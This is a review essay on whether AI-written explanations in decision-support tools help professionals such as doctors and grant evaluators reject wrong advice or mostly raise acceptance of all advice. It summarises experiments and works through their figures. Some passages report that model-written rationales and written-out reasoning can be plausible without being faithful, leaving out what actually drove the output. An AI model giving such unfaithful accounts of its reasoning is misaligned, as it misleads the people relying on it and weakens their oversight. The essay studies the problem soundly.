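# AI explanations as ready-made justifications for professional decisions

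## What an AI explanation is, and what adopting it would mean

A decision-support system is software that gives a professional a recommendation about a case, such as a diagnosis for a doctor, a risk rating for an auditor, or a score for someone evaluating applications. Many of these systems also display a reason for the recommendation. When a language model writes the reason, the result is a fluent paragraph much like the one the professional has to write anyway, so she can adopt the reason along with the recommendation.

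Suppose a psychiatrist is treating a patient with depression. Her software recommends mirtazapine, an antidepressant that tends to make people sleepy and hungry. Below the recommendation is a short explanation that the patient sleeps badly and has lost six kilos, and that this drug may help with both. She agrees, prescribes it, and writes in the notes that she chose it because of the insomnia and weight loss.

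The scene is invented but close to real research and practice. In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues, 2021), 220 clinicians received descriptions of depressed patients, some with a machine recommendation and an explanation attached. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes a system that Zhongshan Hospital has run since December 2022, which recommends insulin doses and displays explanations for them.

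The prescription shows that the psychiatrist accepted the advice, but not whether she checked the reason for it. If she had opened the chart, she might have found that the patient lost the weight by dieting, months before the depression began, which would have removed half the case for mirtazapine. The notes also don't show whose reason it is now. She may have thought of the insomnia before she read the screen, been persuaded by the paragraph, or copied it to save time.

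### Explanations and justifications

An explanation is anything a system displays as the reason for its recommendation, whether or not it reflects how the system produced that recommendation. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a literature review, uses a stricter definition, under which material is an explanation only if it has explanatory value for a particular person in a particular situation. That definition suits someone designing a good display, but the broader one is better for studying influence, because misleading text can also change what a clinician prescribes.

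A justification is a reason offered to show that a decision is right or defensible, which is different from an account of what caused it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) makes a related distinction between normative reasons, which favour an action, and motivating reasons, for which someone acts. One of its examples is a Chancellor who introduces a sugar tax. The tax will reduce child obesity, which is a normative reason for it, but a corrupt Chancellor might introduce it because her husband's low-sugar drinks company stands to gain. She could defend the tax using only true statements about obesity, even though reducing obesity wasn't why she introduced it.

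An AI explanation can have the same gap without any corruption. Insomnia and weight loss may be good reasons to prescribe mirtazapine, but the model's output may have depended on something else, such as the prescribing habits of the clinic whose records it was trained on. *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!* (2023), a critique of explainable AI, argues that good reasons and actual reasons very often differ in that field. It also rejects the argument that we should accept such justifications from machines because people often justify their actions without knowing their real reasons either.

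The reply is partly right, though. A psychiatrist choosing a drug mostly needs to know whether the stated considerations are true and whether they favour the drug, and she can check both without knowing anything about the model. But if the output came from a quirk in the training records, she will get no warning of it from the model's explanation.

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reflects what actually produced the output. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) contrasts it with plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. An explanation written after the output can easily be plausible without being faithful. In one common design, a model produces an answer, and a separate text generator trained on human-written explanations then writes the reason for it. The generator learns to write text that resembles those explanations, but nothing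 in the procedure ties its text to the computation that produced the answer.

*State over Tokens* (2025) gathers evidence that the reasoning a language model writes out on the way to an answer can omit factors that affected the answer. Hildt (2025) describes a similar problem with visual explanations in *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* In her example, networks classify brain scans for signs of Alzheimer's disease, and a second, simpler model marks the regions that mattered. The simpler model only approximates the network, so the marks may be inaccurate.

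One form of AI explanation, feature attribution, shows how much each input, or each region of an image, contributed to the output. On the psychiatrist's screen it might be a bar chart with a longer bar for insomnia than for weight loss, and on a scan it would be coloured patches.

An example-based explanation shows similar past cases, or typical examples of the predicted class. The psychiatrist might see four earlier patients with poor sleep and weight loss who recovered on mirtazapine. She would have to work out for herself which similarities matter.

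A written rationale is an explanation in ordinary sentences, today usually generated by a language model. The paragraph about sleep and weight is an example, and it could go into a clinical note almost unchanged.

### A check on the advice, or an argument for it

Black-box advice is a recommendation shown without an explanation, and professionals sometimes ignore it. Hildt describes a neural network that listened to emergency calls and alerted dispatchers to suspected cardiac arrests without giving a reason. On recorded calls, it identified more cardiac arrests than the dispatchers did, and faster. Yet in a randomized trial, dispatchers who received the alerts did not identify significantly more cases than dispatchers who didn't. Nobody has studied why, but Hildt thinks poor training and a lack of trust are plausible causes.

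Explanations are offered in the hope that a professional who sees the reason for a piece of advice can spot a bad reason and reject the advice. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, a radiology study, states that explanations can help physicians understand and verify the rationale for a suggested diagnosis. This works only if the reasons given for wrong advice look worse than the reasons given for right advice. The professional also has to engage in scrutiny, which means checking the advice and its stated reason against the case itself. She has to know enough to recognise the flaw, and then she has to act on it. A generator that produces convincing text for any output fails the first condition, because its reason for the wrong drug will read as well as its reason for the right one.

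The reason may instead work as an argument for the advice. The psychiatrist reads only arguments for mirtazapine and becomes more likely to prescribe it, whether or not it suits the patient. This worry predates language models. Many early expert systems, programs that applied hand-written rules, explained their conclusions by printing the rules. Developers found this inadequate and began to add arguments for the conclusions, which researchers credited with better adoption. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* warns that this kind of justification can turn into persuasion. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) defines an explanation as plausible if it makes the model's prediction convincing, whether or not the prediction is correct.

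The dispatchers' case shows how easy it is to confuse the two ideas. Hildt cites a suggestion that explanations could make dispatchers trust the alerts and comply with them more. That would save lives when the alert is right. But the tool also produced a relatively high number of false alerts, and more compliance with those would send ambulances to the wrong places. Some evidence from health professionals suggests that explanations increase compliance without improving the detection of errors. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust* (Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues, 2024) summarises a study of 41 medical practitioners who were more inclined to accept recommendations that came with explanations, but did not get better at identifying incorrect ones.

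People can also over-accept advice for reasons unrelated to explanations. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation instead of looking for evidence and weighing it oneself. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones. A test of explanations therefore needs a comparison group that sees the same advice without an explanation, so that researchers can tell how much of the acceptance the explanation caused.

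### Why accuracy is not enough

Acceptance means making the final decision the AI recommended; many studies call it adherence or reliance. Overreliance means accepting wrong advice. Appropriate reliance means accepting correct advice and rejecting wrong advice.

| | Professional accepts | Professional rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice is right** | Correct decision (appropriate reliance) | Wrong decision (underreliance) |
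| **Advice is wrong** | Wrong decision (overreliance) | Correct decision (appropriate reliance) |

When there are more than two options, a decision in the bottom right cell can still be wrong, because a psychiatrist can reject one wrong drug and choose another.

If explanations improve judgment, people should accept less of the wrong advice without accepting less of the right advice. If explanations only persuade, acceptance should rise in both rows. Average accuracy can't separate these, as Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, point out: it can go up solely because people adhere more. The algebra is short. Let p be the share of advice that is right, a the rate at which people accept right advice, and b the rate at which they accept wrong advice. Then

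accuracy = p × a + (1 − p) × (1 − b).

If an explanation raises a and b by the same amount d, people agree with the AI more often whether it is right or wrong, and they are no better at telling the difference. Accuracy changes by (2p − 1) × d, which is positive whenever the AI is right more than half the time. If the AI is right in 75% of cases, raising both agreement rates by ten percentage points raises accuracy by five points.

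*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 240 people, none of them professional car dealers or appraisers, judged whether used cars were overpriced, with advice that was right 75% of the time. One group saw only the overall recommendation. Another also saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the specifications, with a written reason for every verdict. The group with this fullest display was more accurate than the group that saw only the recommendation (66.9% against 61.8%). It accepted right advice more often (77.4% against 67.8%) but rejected wrong advice less often (35.4% against 43.8%).

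The drop in rejections should be interpreted with caution. Across all four versions of the display, the researchers found a clear difference in how people handled right advice but no statistically detectable difference for wrong advice, which made up only a quarter of the trials. So there is no sign that the fuller display helped people tell right advice from wrong, but the experiment doesn't prove that it did harm either. The extra agreement did help on average, since someone who accepted all the advice would have scored 75%, better than any group did. But that is a poor argument for keeping a professional in the process if her job is to catch the 25% that is wrong.

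Another problem with measuring acceptance is that the psychiatrist might have prescribed mirtazapine anyway. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) notes that simple acceptance doesn't distinguish real reliance from prior agreement. Some researchers therefore ask for a decision before showing the advice and count how often people switch. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) similarly defines overreliance narrowly, as starting with the right answer and abandoning it for wrong advice. Schoeffer and colleagues object that many real decisions include no unaided first attempt, and that people may anchor on whatever they said first. Researchers have mostly used both designs to study novices, who took part in 20 of the 22 experiments on appropriate reliance that Raees and Papangelis reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026).

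### Owning a reason and answering for a decision

Ownership of reasoning means treating a reason as one's own. A person can do this by endorsing it, by remembering it as her own idea, or by presenting it to others as hers, and each leaves different evidence.

The psychiatrist endorses the reason if she judges that insomnia and weight loss favour mirtazapine and decides on that ground. It is then her motivating reason, wherever it came from. This is not improper, since doctors often adopt good reasons from colleagues. The prescription alone can't show endorsement, because she might accept the drug but reject the explanation. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) separated agreement with a decision from agreement with the reasons for it, using everyday moral dilemmas and 121 lay participants. Asked which AI advisor they would consult, participants most often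 (40% of choices) picked one that argued from their own priorities to the opposite decision. To observe endorsement, a researcher could ask the psychiatrist about the reason separately from the recommendation, then remove the reason by telling her that the weight loss was deliberate. If she keeps the prescription and finds a new argument for it, the weight loss probably had little influence on her decision.

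Remembering a reason as self-generated involves source memory, the memory of where, when and how one acquired something, so it has to be tested later. In *The AI Memory Gap*, Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2025) had 184 online participants think up solutions to problems and write a sentence about each, sometimes with a chatbot. A week later, the participants saw those items mixed with unfamiliar ones and tried to recall which had involved AI. In an equivalent test, the psychiatrist would see a list of reasons and try to recall which she had thought of before reading the screen. Remembering one of the software's reasons as her own would count as ownership, while crediting the software with her own idea would only be a source error.

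When a professional presents an AI's reason as their own, it appears in their notes with no mention of the software. A match alone doesn't prove borrowing, since a competent psychiatrist might write about insomnia unprompted, so a researcher also needs notes from clinicians who never saw the explanation. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomized trial, made a comparison of this kind. A classifier did about as well as chance at identifying which physicians' notes came from chatbot-assisted consultations. That is decent evidence that working physicians did not copy wholesale, though a search for systematic differences could miss the occasional borrowed reason.

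People can also sign a text they don't regard as their own. *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks* (Wei, Subbiah and colleagues, 2026) surveyed a small sample of mostly heavy AI users and found that people disowned work when they had only approved the AI's suggestions. Their willingness to disclose AI use depended more on the norms around them than on how much the work felt like theirs.

Felt responsibility is how far a person regards the decision and its consequences as hers to answer for. The psychiatrist could know that the paragraph came from the software and still hold herself fully answerable for the prescription. Researchers mostly measure felt responsibility by asking people about it. In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026), a study of people reporting illegal online content, participants rated on a seven-point scale how responsible they felt for the outcomes of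 their decisions and, separately, whether they were just following the AI. In *Don't blame me* (2026), participants overseeing an automated system felt less responsible when the interface let them select only one action than when it offered two, four or six.

People's answers about responsibility can depend on how the question is worded. One participant in *The Interviewer's Perspective* (2026), a study of AI assistance for interviewers, insisted that an AI-suggested question would be his responsibility if he chose to ask it, but he also expected to feel "less guilty" if it backfired. Most of the German general-practice trainees in *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning* likewise maintained that responsibility stays with the physician, though they may have been repeating a professional rule as much as reporting what they felt. Asking about guilt after a bad outcome gets closer to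 the feeling. Studies such as *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution*, which uses a legal case, ask observers whom they hold responsible, so they don't measure what the decision-maker feels.

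## How explanations change acceptance of right and wrong advice

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal et al., 2021) examined whether explanations help a person and an AI do better together than either does alone. According to Mishra and colleagues' summary, explanations made people accept more advice, both correct and incorrect.

Several teams have since run similar tests in which a language model wrote the explanations. Most of their participants were students or members of the public, so there is less evidence about working professionals than the number of experiments suggests.

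### Medical students choosing a drug

*When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm* (Khanna, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 257 medical students in Wuhan, China. The students, whom the researchers often call physicians, were in the fourth to sixth years of their training. Each student worked through 15 cases from a bank of 817 Chinese exam questions. Each case described a patient and listed five drugs, one of them correct. GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, had answered all 817 questions and got 73.4% right. The students got 61.7% right on ten similar questions without help, so on average they could gain from the advice.

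The researchers randomly assigned the students to four groups. Half the students saw a single recommended drug, and the other half saw the AI's top two choices with a probability for each. Within each half, some students also saw a written explanation. In one example, the patient was a 68-year-old man with a past heart attack and very high triglycerides, a type of blood fat. The AI gave atorvastatin a 70% chance of being the right answer and fenofibrate 30%. In its explanation, the AI reviewed his lab results and recommended a statin first for patients at such high risk, but noted that fenofibrate works particularly well on severe triglyceride problems.

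Each student divided 100 percentage points among the five drugs according to how likely they thought each was to be correct, once before seeing the advice and again afterward. The researchers paid students by a quadratic scoring rule, under which people earn the most on average by stating what they really believe. "Accuracy" in this experiment means the average probability that students gave to the correct drug, rather than the share of cases in which they would have prescribed it.

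When the AI was right, explanations raised accuracy from 87.4% to 93.7%, a gain of 6.3 points. When the AI was wrong, they lowered it from 14.3% to 9.4%, a loss of 4.9 points. Since the AI was right 73.4% of the time, the net effect was

0.734 × 6.3 − 0.266 × 4.9 = 4.6 − 1.3 = 3.3 points.

So the explanations helped on average. The benefit would be smaller with a less accurate AI, and the gain and the loss would cancel out at an AI accuracy of 4.9 / 11.2, or about 44%. This holds only if both effects stay the same size with a worse AI, which is doubtful, because people who knew that an AI was usually wrong would presumably also give less weight to its reasons.

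The averages also conceal large differences between students who started with the right drug and students who didn't. This table shows the average probability on the correct drug after the advice:

| Student's first choice | AI advice | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 96.2% | 96.8% |
| Wrong | Right | 74.6% | 88.4% |
| Right | Wrong | 35.7% | 21.3% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 4.9% | 3.6% |

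Almost all the benefit went to students who had picked the wrong drug and then received right advice. Students who had picked the right drug and then read an argument for a wrong one suffered most of the harm, losing about 14 points. The overall loss is about five points because, judging from the averages, students started with the right drug in only about three in ten of the cases the AI got wrong.

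*Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports another trial, which randomized 111 novice medical students. Misleading AI explanations significantly reduced their diagnostic accuracy, while correct explanations did not significantly improve it compared with a control group without explanations.

Khanna and colleagues found that, when the AI was wrong, explanations lowered students' performance by 6.6 points in the groups that saw probabilities and by 3.1 points in the groups that saw a single recommendation. The larger drop is surprising because a student who sees "70%" knows that the AI could be wrong. The researchers conclude that a persuasive explanation makes students treat an uncertain answer as certain, but I am less sure.

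The two losses differ by 3.5 points, but the reported standard errors imply an uncertainty of about 3.2 points on that difference, so it could easily be due to chance. When the AI was wrong, students who saw probabilities and an explanation still gave the correct drug slightly more weight (11.6%) than students who saw a single recommendation with no explanation (10.4%).

### How much weight the reason adds

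Khanna and colleagues explain their result with a model based on Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence. Suppose a student thinks a drug has a 30% chance of being correct, and then the AI recommends it. She knows that the AI is right 73% of the time and that, when wrong, it is equally likely to name any of the other drugs. Under Bayes' rule, her estimate rises from 30% to 82%.

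The model then multiplies the odds in favour of the recommended drug by a persuasiveness weight, exp(λq). Here q is how good the explanation seems to her, from 0 to 1, and λ is how easily explanations sway her. If they don't sway her at all, λ is zero, the weight is 1, and she ends up at 82% as before. The weight grows as the explanation becomes more convincing or as she becomes easier to sway.

The weight doesn't depend on whether the drug is correct. The researchers assume that explanations for wrong drugs seem just as good, on average, as explanations for right ones, because the AI writes from what it has observed about the case, without access to the true answer. But an explanation for a wrong drug might still contain a flaw that a good student can spot, so the assumption needs evidence.

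To estimate how much weight students gave the advice, the researchers used Bayes' rule to calculate how accurate the AI would have to be to justify each student's change in belief. When explained advice was right, the required accuracy averaged 88.2%. In the example, that would move a belief from 30% to 93%, instead of to 82%. An AI with 73% accuracy is right 2.7 times for every error, while one with 88.2% accuracy is right 7.5 times.

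The explanations caused only part of that inflation. Students who saw no explanation already treated right advice as if the AI were 83.9% accurate, which is odds of 5.2 to 1, so the explanations multiplied the odds by about 1.4. Giving a recommendation more weight than the AI's average record supports is also not always a mistake, because a student who checks the stated reason against the patient and finds it sound should be more confident than usual.

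Wrong advice is a better test, because scrutiny should lower a student's confidence in it. Instead, the implied accuracy rose from 75.8% without explanations to 79.2% with them. That rise is small enough to be chance, but there is no sign of a fall. With explanations, students were also more certain of their final answers when the AI was wrong. Their average certainty rose from 0.840 to 0.886, on a scale where 0.2 means equal belief in all five drugs and 1 means complete certainty about one. A doctor who is more certain of a wrong answer has less reason to order another test or ask a colleague.

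The exact sizes of these effects are less certain than their direction. The figures above come from the December 2025 version of the paper. *AI Transparency Paradox*, an undated and apparently earlier draft by Khanna, Wang and colleagues, describes the same number of students and decisions but gives a gain of 4.3 points and a loss of 4.6. It states a net benefit of 3.2 points, but its own figures imply about 1.9, and a break-even accuracy of 52% instead of 44%. The undated draft also attributes the 14-point effects to students who were uncertain before the advice, while the December version attributes them to students whose first choice was right or wrong.

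The money figures deserve even less weight. Khanna and colleagues assume 500 million AI-assisted diagnoses a year and a cost of $11,000 per error, and they value universal explanations at $1.82 billion a year, but multiplying those assumptions by a 3.3-point gain gives about $181 billion. Both figures depend on the assumption that a change in students' stated beliefs about exam questions would reduce errors in real clinics by the same amount.

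### Evaluators screening proposals

Unlike exam questions, much professional judgment has no answer key. A field experiment at MIT Solve, a platform that funds social ventures through annual challenges, tested explanations in that setting. Its 228 evaluators made 3,002 decisions about whether to advance or reject 48 real proposals for a global health challenge. They worked without AI, with a pass-or-fail recommendation from GPT-4, or with the same kind of recommendation and a written rationale.

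This experiment is among the closest to professional practice of those described here, but 156 of the evaluators were community screeners. The other 72 were experts, whom the researchers defined as people with ties to MIT Solve, such as employees, sponsors and reviewers.

Different versions of *The Narrative AI Advantage?* by Lane, Boussioux and colleagues describe the results differently. An early version reports that evaluators who saw an AI recommendation, with or without a rationale, were 9 percentage points more likely to reject a proposal than those without AI help. The rationale made no significant difference when the AI recommended advancing a proposal or rejecting it on a factual criterion. But when the AI recommended rejection on a subjective criterion, evaluators who saw a rationale followed the recommendation 12 percentage points more often than those who saw only the recommendation.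 Experts and non-experts reacted similarly. A plausible explanation is that evaluators could check a factual claim against the application but had little way to check a claim about a proposal's promise.

The early text also includes weak evidence that some people used the rationales to scrutinize the AI's advice. The researchers tracked mouse clicks and found that evaluators who engaged more with a recommendation to reject on factual grounds were more likely to override it, especially when it came with a rationale. But the engagement may not have caused the overrides, since evaluators who already doubted the AI might have clicked around to find support for their doubts.

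In *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) also report on decision quality. They write that AI advice, with or without rationales, led to better screening than human judgment alone. Rationales increased compliance but did not improve decision quality over black-box advice.

The newest version, from 2026, is less favourable to rationales. *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) reports that, in this version, black-box advice improved decision quality but advice with rationales did not. Evaluators were particularly likely to follow an explained recommendation to reject, and they turned down more proposals that an expert panel thought should advance.

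In both versions, rationales raised compliance but didn't make decisions better than black-box advice did. The versions differ on whether advice with a rationale was better than no AI at all. Wright doesn't explain the change, but it may come from the scoring, which used expert opinion as the benchmark. With rationales, evaluators let through fewer weak proposals but also rejected more promising ones, according to *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a summary by the technology firm Okoone. The net effect depends on how much weight each error gets, so a modest change in the benchmark or the analysis could reverse the conclusion. The 2026 finding should take precedence because it is the latest, but the claim that rationales cancel the benefit of AI advice needs replication.

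### Larger samples of lay people

Online experiments can separate right and wrong advice more cleanly, but their participants have no professional stake in the task. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) report an experiment with 320 participants, which they preregistered by recording their predictions in advance. Participants used a table of facts about a person to judge either whether a student would pass a class or whether an adult earned more than a certain income. They also saw a prediction from GPT-4o, which was right about 70% of the time. Some saw only the prediction, while others also saw an explanation in a neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

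The neutral explanations significantly increased how often people followed the AI, and the somewhat persuasive ones had a similar but less certain effect. The extremely persuasive explanations had a smaller effect, perhaps because participants found the exaggerated language unconvincing. Accuracy didn't differ detectably between any of the versions. The researchers had expected more persuasive text to increase reliance and reduce accuracy.

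Marusich and colleagues separated the right predictions from the wrong ones to find out why more reliance hadn't produced more accuracy. Participants who saw only the prediction followed it more often when it was right, so they had some ability to tell the difference. With explanations, reliance on wrong predictions rose as much as reliance on right ones, and in some conditions more, even though participants learned after every decision whether they had been correct.

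The split was exploratory, so it is weaker evidence than the overall rise in reliance. The flat accuracy doesn't prove that explanations did particular harm either. When advice is right 70% of the time, raising acceptance of both right and wrong advice by five percentage points would raise accuracy by only two points, which an experiment with 80 people per version could easily miss.

The used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues gives a better estimate of the effect's size. The researchers compared the fullest display with the barest, but they also compared everyone who saw written reasons with everyone who didn't, which isolates the effect of the reasons. Reasons raised acceptance of right advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. They did not detectably change rejection of wrong advice, which was 40.0% without reasons and 37.7% with them. Overall accuracy rose by about three percentage points.

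This is a benefit, and the researchers had predicted it. But the effect of explanations on acceptance did not differ detectably between right and wrong advice, so there is no good evidence that they helped people tell the two apart. The data on wrong advice are compatible with anything from a fall of about eight points in correct rejections to a rise of about four. The separate verdicts on photographs and specifications were more clearly harmful, reducing rejections of wrong advice from 41.9% to 35.8%.

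### Null results and reversals

Explanations don't always raise acceptance. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026) tested a prototype that suggested changes to a ward's schedule, such as giving a nurse the day off when a shift had too many staff. The participants were nurses and shift planners, who make such decisions at work. They liked the explanations, but the explanations did not significantly affect whether they accepted the advice or how confident they felt.

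This is useful evidence because the participants were professionals. But they wore eye-tracking glasses and thought aloud while working, a method better suited to observing people closely than to detecting a difference of a few points. Thinking aloud may also have made them more careful. The explanations were brief, such as a note that a change would reduce overstaffing, and planners could check them against the staffing numbers on the screen. Explanations like these are less likely to persuade people than a paragraph defending a diagnosis.

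Explanations can reduce acceptance if they reveal something people object to. In Chan's *Preference for Explainable AI* (2026), participants acted as lenders and received an AI's predictions of default risk. When explanations revealed that the AI penalised non-White or female borrowers, participants overrode its profit-maximising recommendation more often. Similarly, in an experiment described in Texas McCombs' *When Should Humans Override AI?*, participants were 4.5 points more likely to override the AI when the explanation highlighted gender than when it highlighted factors relevant to the task. The extra overrides were no more accurate, so the explanations changed how much people trusted the AI without helping them find its errors.

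Some evidence also points to real improvement. Mishra and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which explanations showing the importance of each feature increased acceptance of right advice without reducing rejection of wrong advice. They also cite a study in which inconsistencies within an explanation made people rely less on wrong answers specifically. The inconsistencies may have helped because readers can notice them without knowing the subject.

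Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments, mostly measure how well people decide rather than whether they accept the AI's advice. Marusich and colleagues cite one from 2022, by Schemmer and colleagues, which found that explanations generally don't improve decisions beyond what the AI's prediction achieves alone. Another, cited by Mishra and colleagues, covers 106 experiments and found that people working with an AI did worse on average than the better of the two working alone. The medical students in Wuhan fit this pattern. Even the most accurate group averaged 72.1%, slightly below the 73.4% they would have scored by putting all their belief in the AI's answer every time.

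### When the effect appears, and how large it is

In the experiments that measured it directly, a written explanation typically changed acceptance or belief by about two to six percentage points. Showing the advice alone can have a much larger effect. Okoone reports that evaluators at MIT Solve agreed with the AI's recommendation in 54% of cases when they couldn't see it, and in about 75% when they could, with or without a rationale. If those figures are right, the rationale mainly affected which recommendations people followed, especially recommendations to reject. The medical students also lost most of their belief in a correct first choice after seeing wrong advice with no explanation.

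The larger effects, of 12 to 14 points, appeared where people had little to check the reason against or had started with a correct answer. The difficulty of checking probably matters in general. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* describes an experiment in which people accepted the AI's answer when checking its explanation was as hard as doing the task themselves.

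Expertise could increase or reduce the harm from wrong advice. Khanna and colleagues found that wrong advice did the most harm to students who were relatively accurate but unsure of themselves, though the groups were small and the differences uncertain. In contrast, MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* reports a dermatology study's lead author as saying that the people who could benefit most from AI are often the most likely to be led astray.

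A rough calculation suggests that explanations could make experienced doctors slightly less accurate. Suppose they would choose the right drug 80% of the time without help, whether the AI is right or wrong, and suppose explanations affected them as they affected the students in the table. Compared with black-box advice, explanations would raise the doctors' accuracy by about 3.2 points when the AI was right, because few doctors would need correcting, and lower it by about 11.8 points when the AI was wrong. With an AI that is right 73.4% of the time, the net loss would be about 0.8 points. Experienced doctors may resist a bad argument better than students do, which would shrink or eliminate the loss, but none of these experiments measured that.

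## Why an unchecked reason persuades

In most of the experiments above, a written explanation moved people a few points toward the AI's advice, often whether or not the advice was right. Researchers have proposed several causes. People may respond to the mere presence of a reason, or to how well it fits the facts in front of them. They may feel that checking the reason isn't worth the effort. Or the reason may make them feel they understand more than they do.

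Almost all the evidence on why an unchecked reason persuades comes from people without professional expertise in the task, most of them recruited online. In one study the judges were language models.

### The presence of a reason

If the presence of a reason is enough to persuade people, an empty reason should work about as well as a good one. Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978) tested this in *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action*. An experimenter asked people at a photocopier to let her use it first. She gave some people no reason, told some she was in a rush, and told others she had to make copies, which is true of everyone at a photocopier. The empty reason worked almost as well as the real one when she had only a few pages, and both worked better than the request alone. When she had many pages, the empty reason worked no better than giving no reason.

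That limit matters here because prescribing a drug is more like the larger favour. People seem to have considered the reason when saying yes would inconvenience them.

An AI explanation that conveys no information is called placebic. *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) found that such explanations can affect trust about as much as real ones, according to a summary in *My, my, how can I resist you?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2023). But people can say they trust a system and still overrule it.

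To study both trust and behaviour, Spillner and colleagues asked 80 online participants whether ten old Eurovision songs had finished first or last. Participants read the lyrics, heard a 20-second clip and gave an answer. They then saw predictions from a supposed AI, which the researchers had rigged to be right half the time. Half the participants also saw a baseless explanation for each prediction. For each explanation, the researchers picked a line of the lyrics at random and had ChatGPT present it as the main reason for the prediction.

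The explanations did not make people follow the AI more. When the AI disagreed with their first answer, participants in both groups switched only 8% of the time on average. Seven people in the explanation group switched at least once, compared with ten in the other group. Stated trust was slightly higher with explanations (a median of −0.22 compared with −0.55, on a scale from −2 to 2), but only 31 people answered the trust questions.

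This is a weak test of the presence account. Hardly anyone in either group switched answers, so there was little acceptance for an explanation to change. Before seeing any explanations, the explanation group had also spent longer on its first answers and got more of them right.

The largest set of placebo comparisons, in *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026), used language models as judges instead of people. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 wrote short texts explaining forecasts of a French household's weekly electricity consumption. The same two models then made a total of 2,730 judgments across five experiments, each of which compared judgments made with and without the texts.

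| Task for the judge | Correct without text | Correct with text |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate how far off the forecast was | 41.7% | 39.2% |
| Same task, with a placebo comparison | 45.0% | 47.9% (placebo: 45.8%) |
| Predict how the forecast would change with different inputs | 53.3% | 57.9% |
| Estimate the error after studying five earlier weeks, with or without texts | 36.4% | 40.5% |
| Recognise that a normal forecast is reliable | 95.0% | 98.3% |
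| Recognise that a forecast from corrupted inputs is unreliable | 30.0% | 15.0% |

Only the difference in the last row was statistically clear, and there the texts did harm.

In the placebo condition, the judge saw a text written for a different week. Average confidence on a five-point scale was 3.81 without a text, 3.90 with the placebo and 3.95 with the text for the right week. Lukassen and colleagues conclude that the presence of text, rather than its content, drives confidence.

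The evidence is weaker than the conclusion suggests. The rise with the placebo narrowly missed statistical significance (p = .051). The difference between the placebo and the right text was also not significant (p = .12), but that doesn't show the two work equally well. In the first experiment, adding a text to the same figures did not clearly raise confidence either. A language model's reaction to a mismatched text is at best a hint of how a doctor would react.

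### Fit with the facts in view

People may judge a story by how well it fits the facts they can see. If so, a reason that fits those facts should persuade more than one that conflicts with them, even when both support the same conclusion.

*Narrative Persuasion* (Barron and Fries, 2024) tested this with an online investment game. An investor saw whether an invented company had succeeded or failed in each of the past ten years. The company had changed its chief executive once during that time, and its chance of success was constant under each one. The investor earned more for accurately estimating the chance of success under the current chief executive.

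An advisor sent the investor an estimate and a supporting story about when the change had happened and how well the company had done before it. Some advisors earned more if the investor was optimistic, some if the investor was pessimistic, and some if the investor was accurate.

One of Barron and Fries's example companies failed in years 1, 4 and 9 and succeeded in the other seven. The story that fits best puts the change after year 4, with a 50% success rate before it and 83% after. If that story were true, the probability of getting exactly this record would be

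0.5⁴ × (5/6)⁵ × (1/6) = 0.0042.

An advisor who wants a pessimistic investor could put the change after year 8 instead, with a 75% success rate before it and 50% after. The probability of the same record is then

0.75⁶ × 0.25² × 0.5² = 0.0028.

The second story fits about two-thirds as well as the best one, so it doesn't look absurd, but it lowers the estimate that matters from 83% to 50%. The advisor made the lower estimate possible by changing details that the investor wasn't trying to predict.

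Investors' estimates moved in the direction their advisors were paid to push them, even when the investors knew that the advisors had no more information than they did.

Barron and Fries tested the effect of fit alone by having 180 investors choose between a story from a human advisor and one from a computer. The computer always gave the true success rate, but its supporting details either fitted the record well or were random. Investors chose the human's story 7.8 percentage points less often when the computer's details fitted well than when they were random. Since the computer gave the true rate in both cases, the details must have made the difference.

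Another comparison more directly tests what an explanation adds to a recommendation. Some investors saw only the advisor's estimate, while others also saw its supporting story. On average, the story made no difference to how close investors came to the estimate, but its effect depended on how well it fit. The results imply that the worst-fitting stories left investors about 3.1 points further from the estimate than no story at all, while the best-fitting ones brought them about 0.8 points closer.

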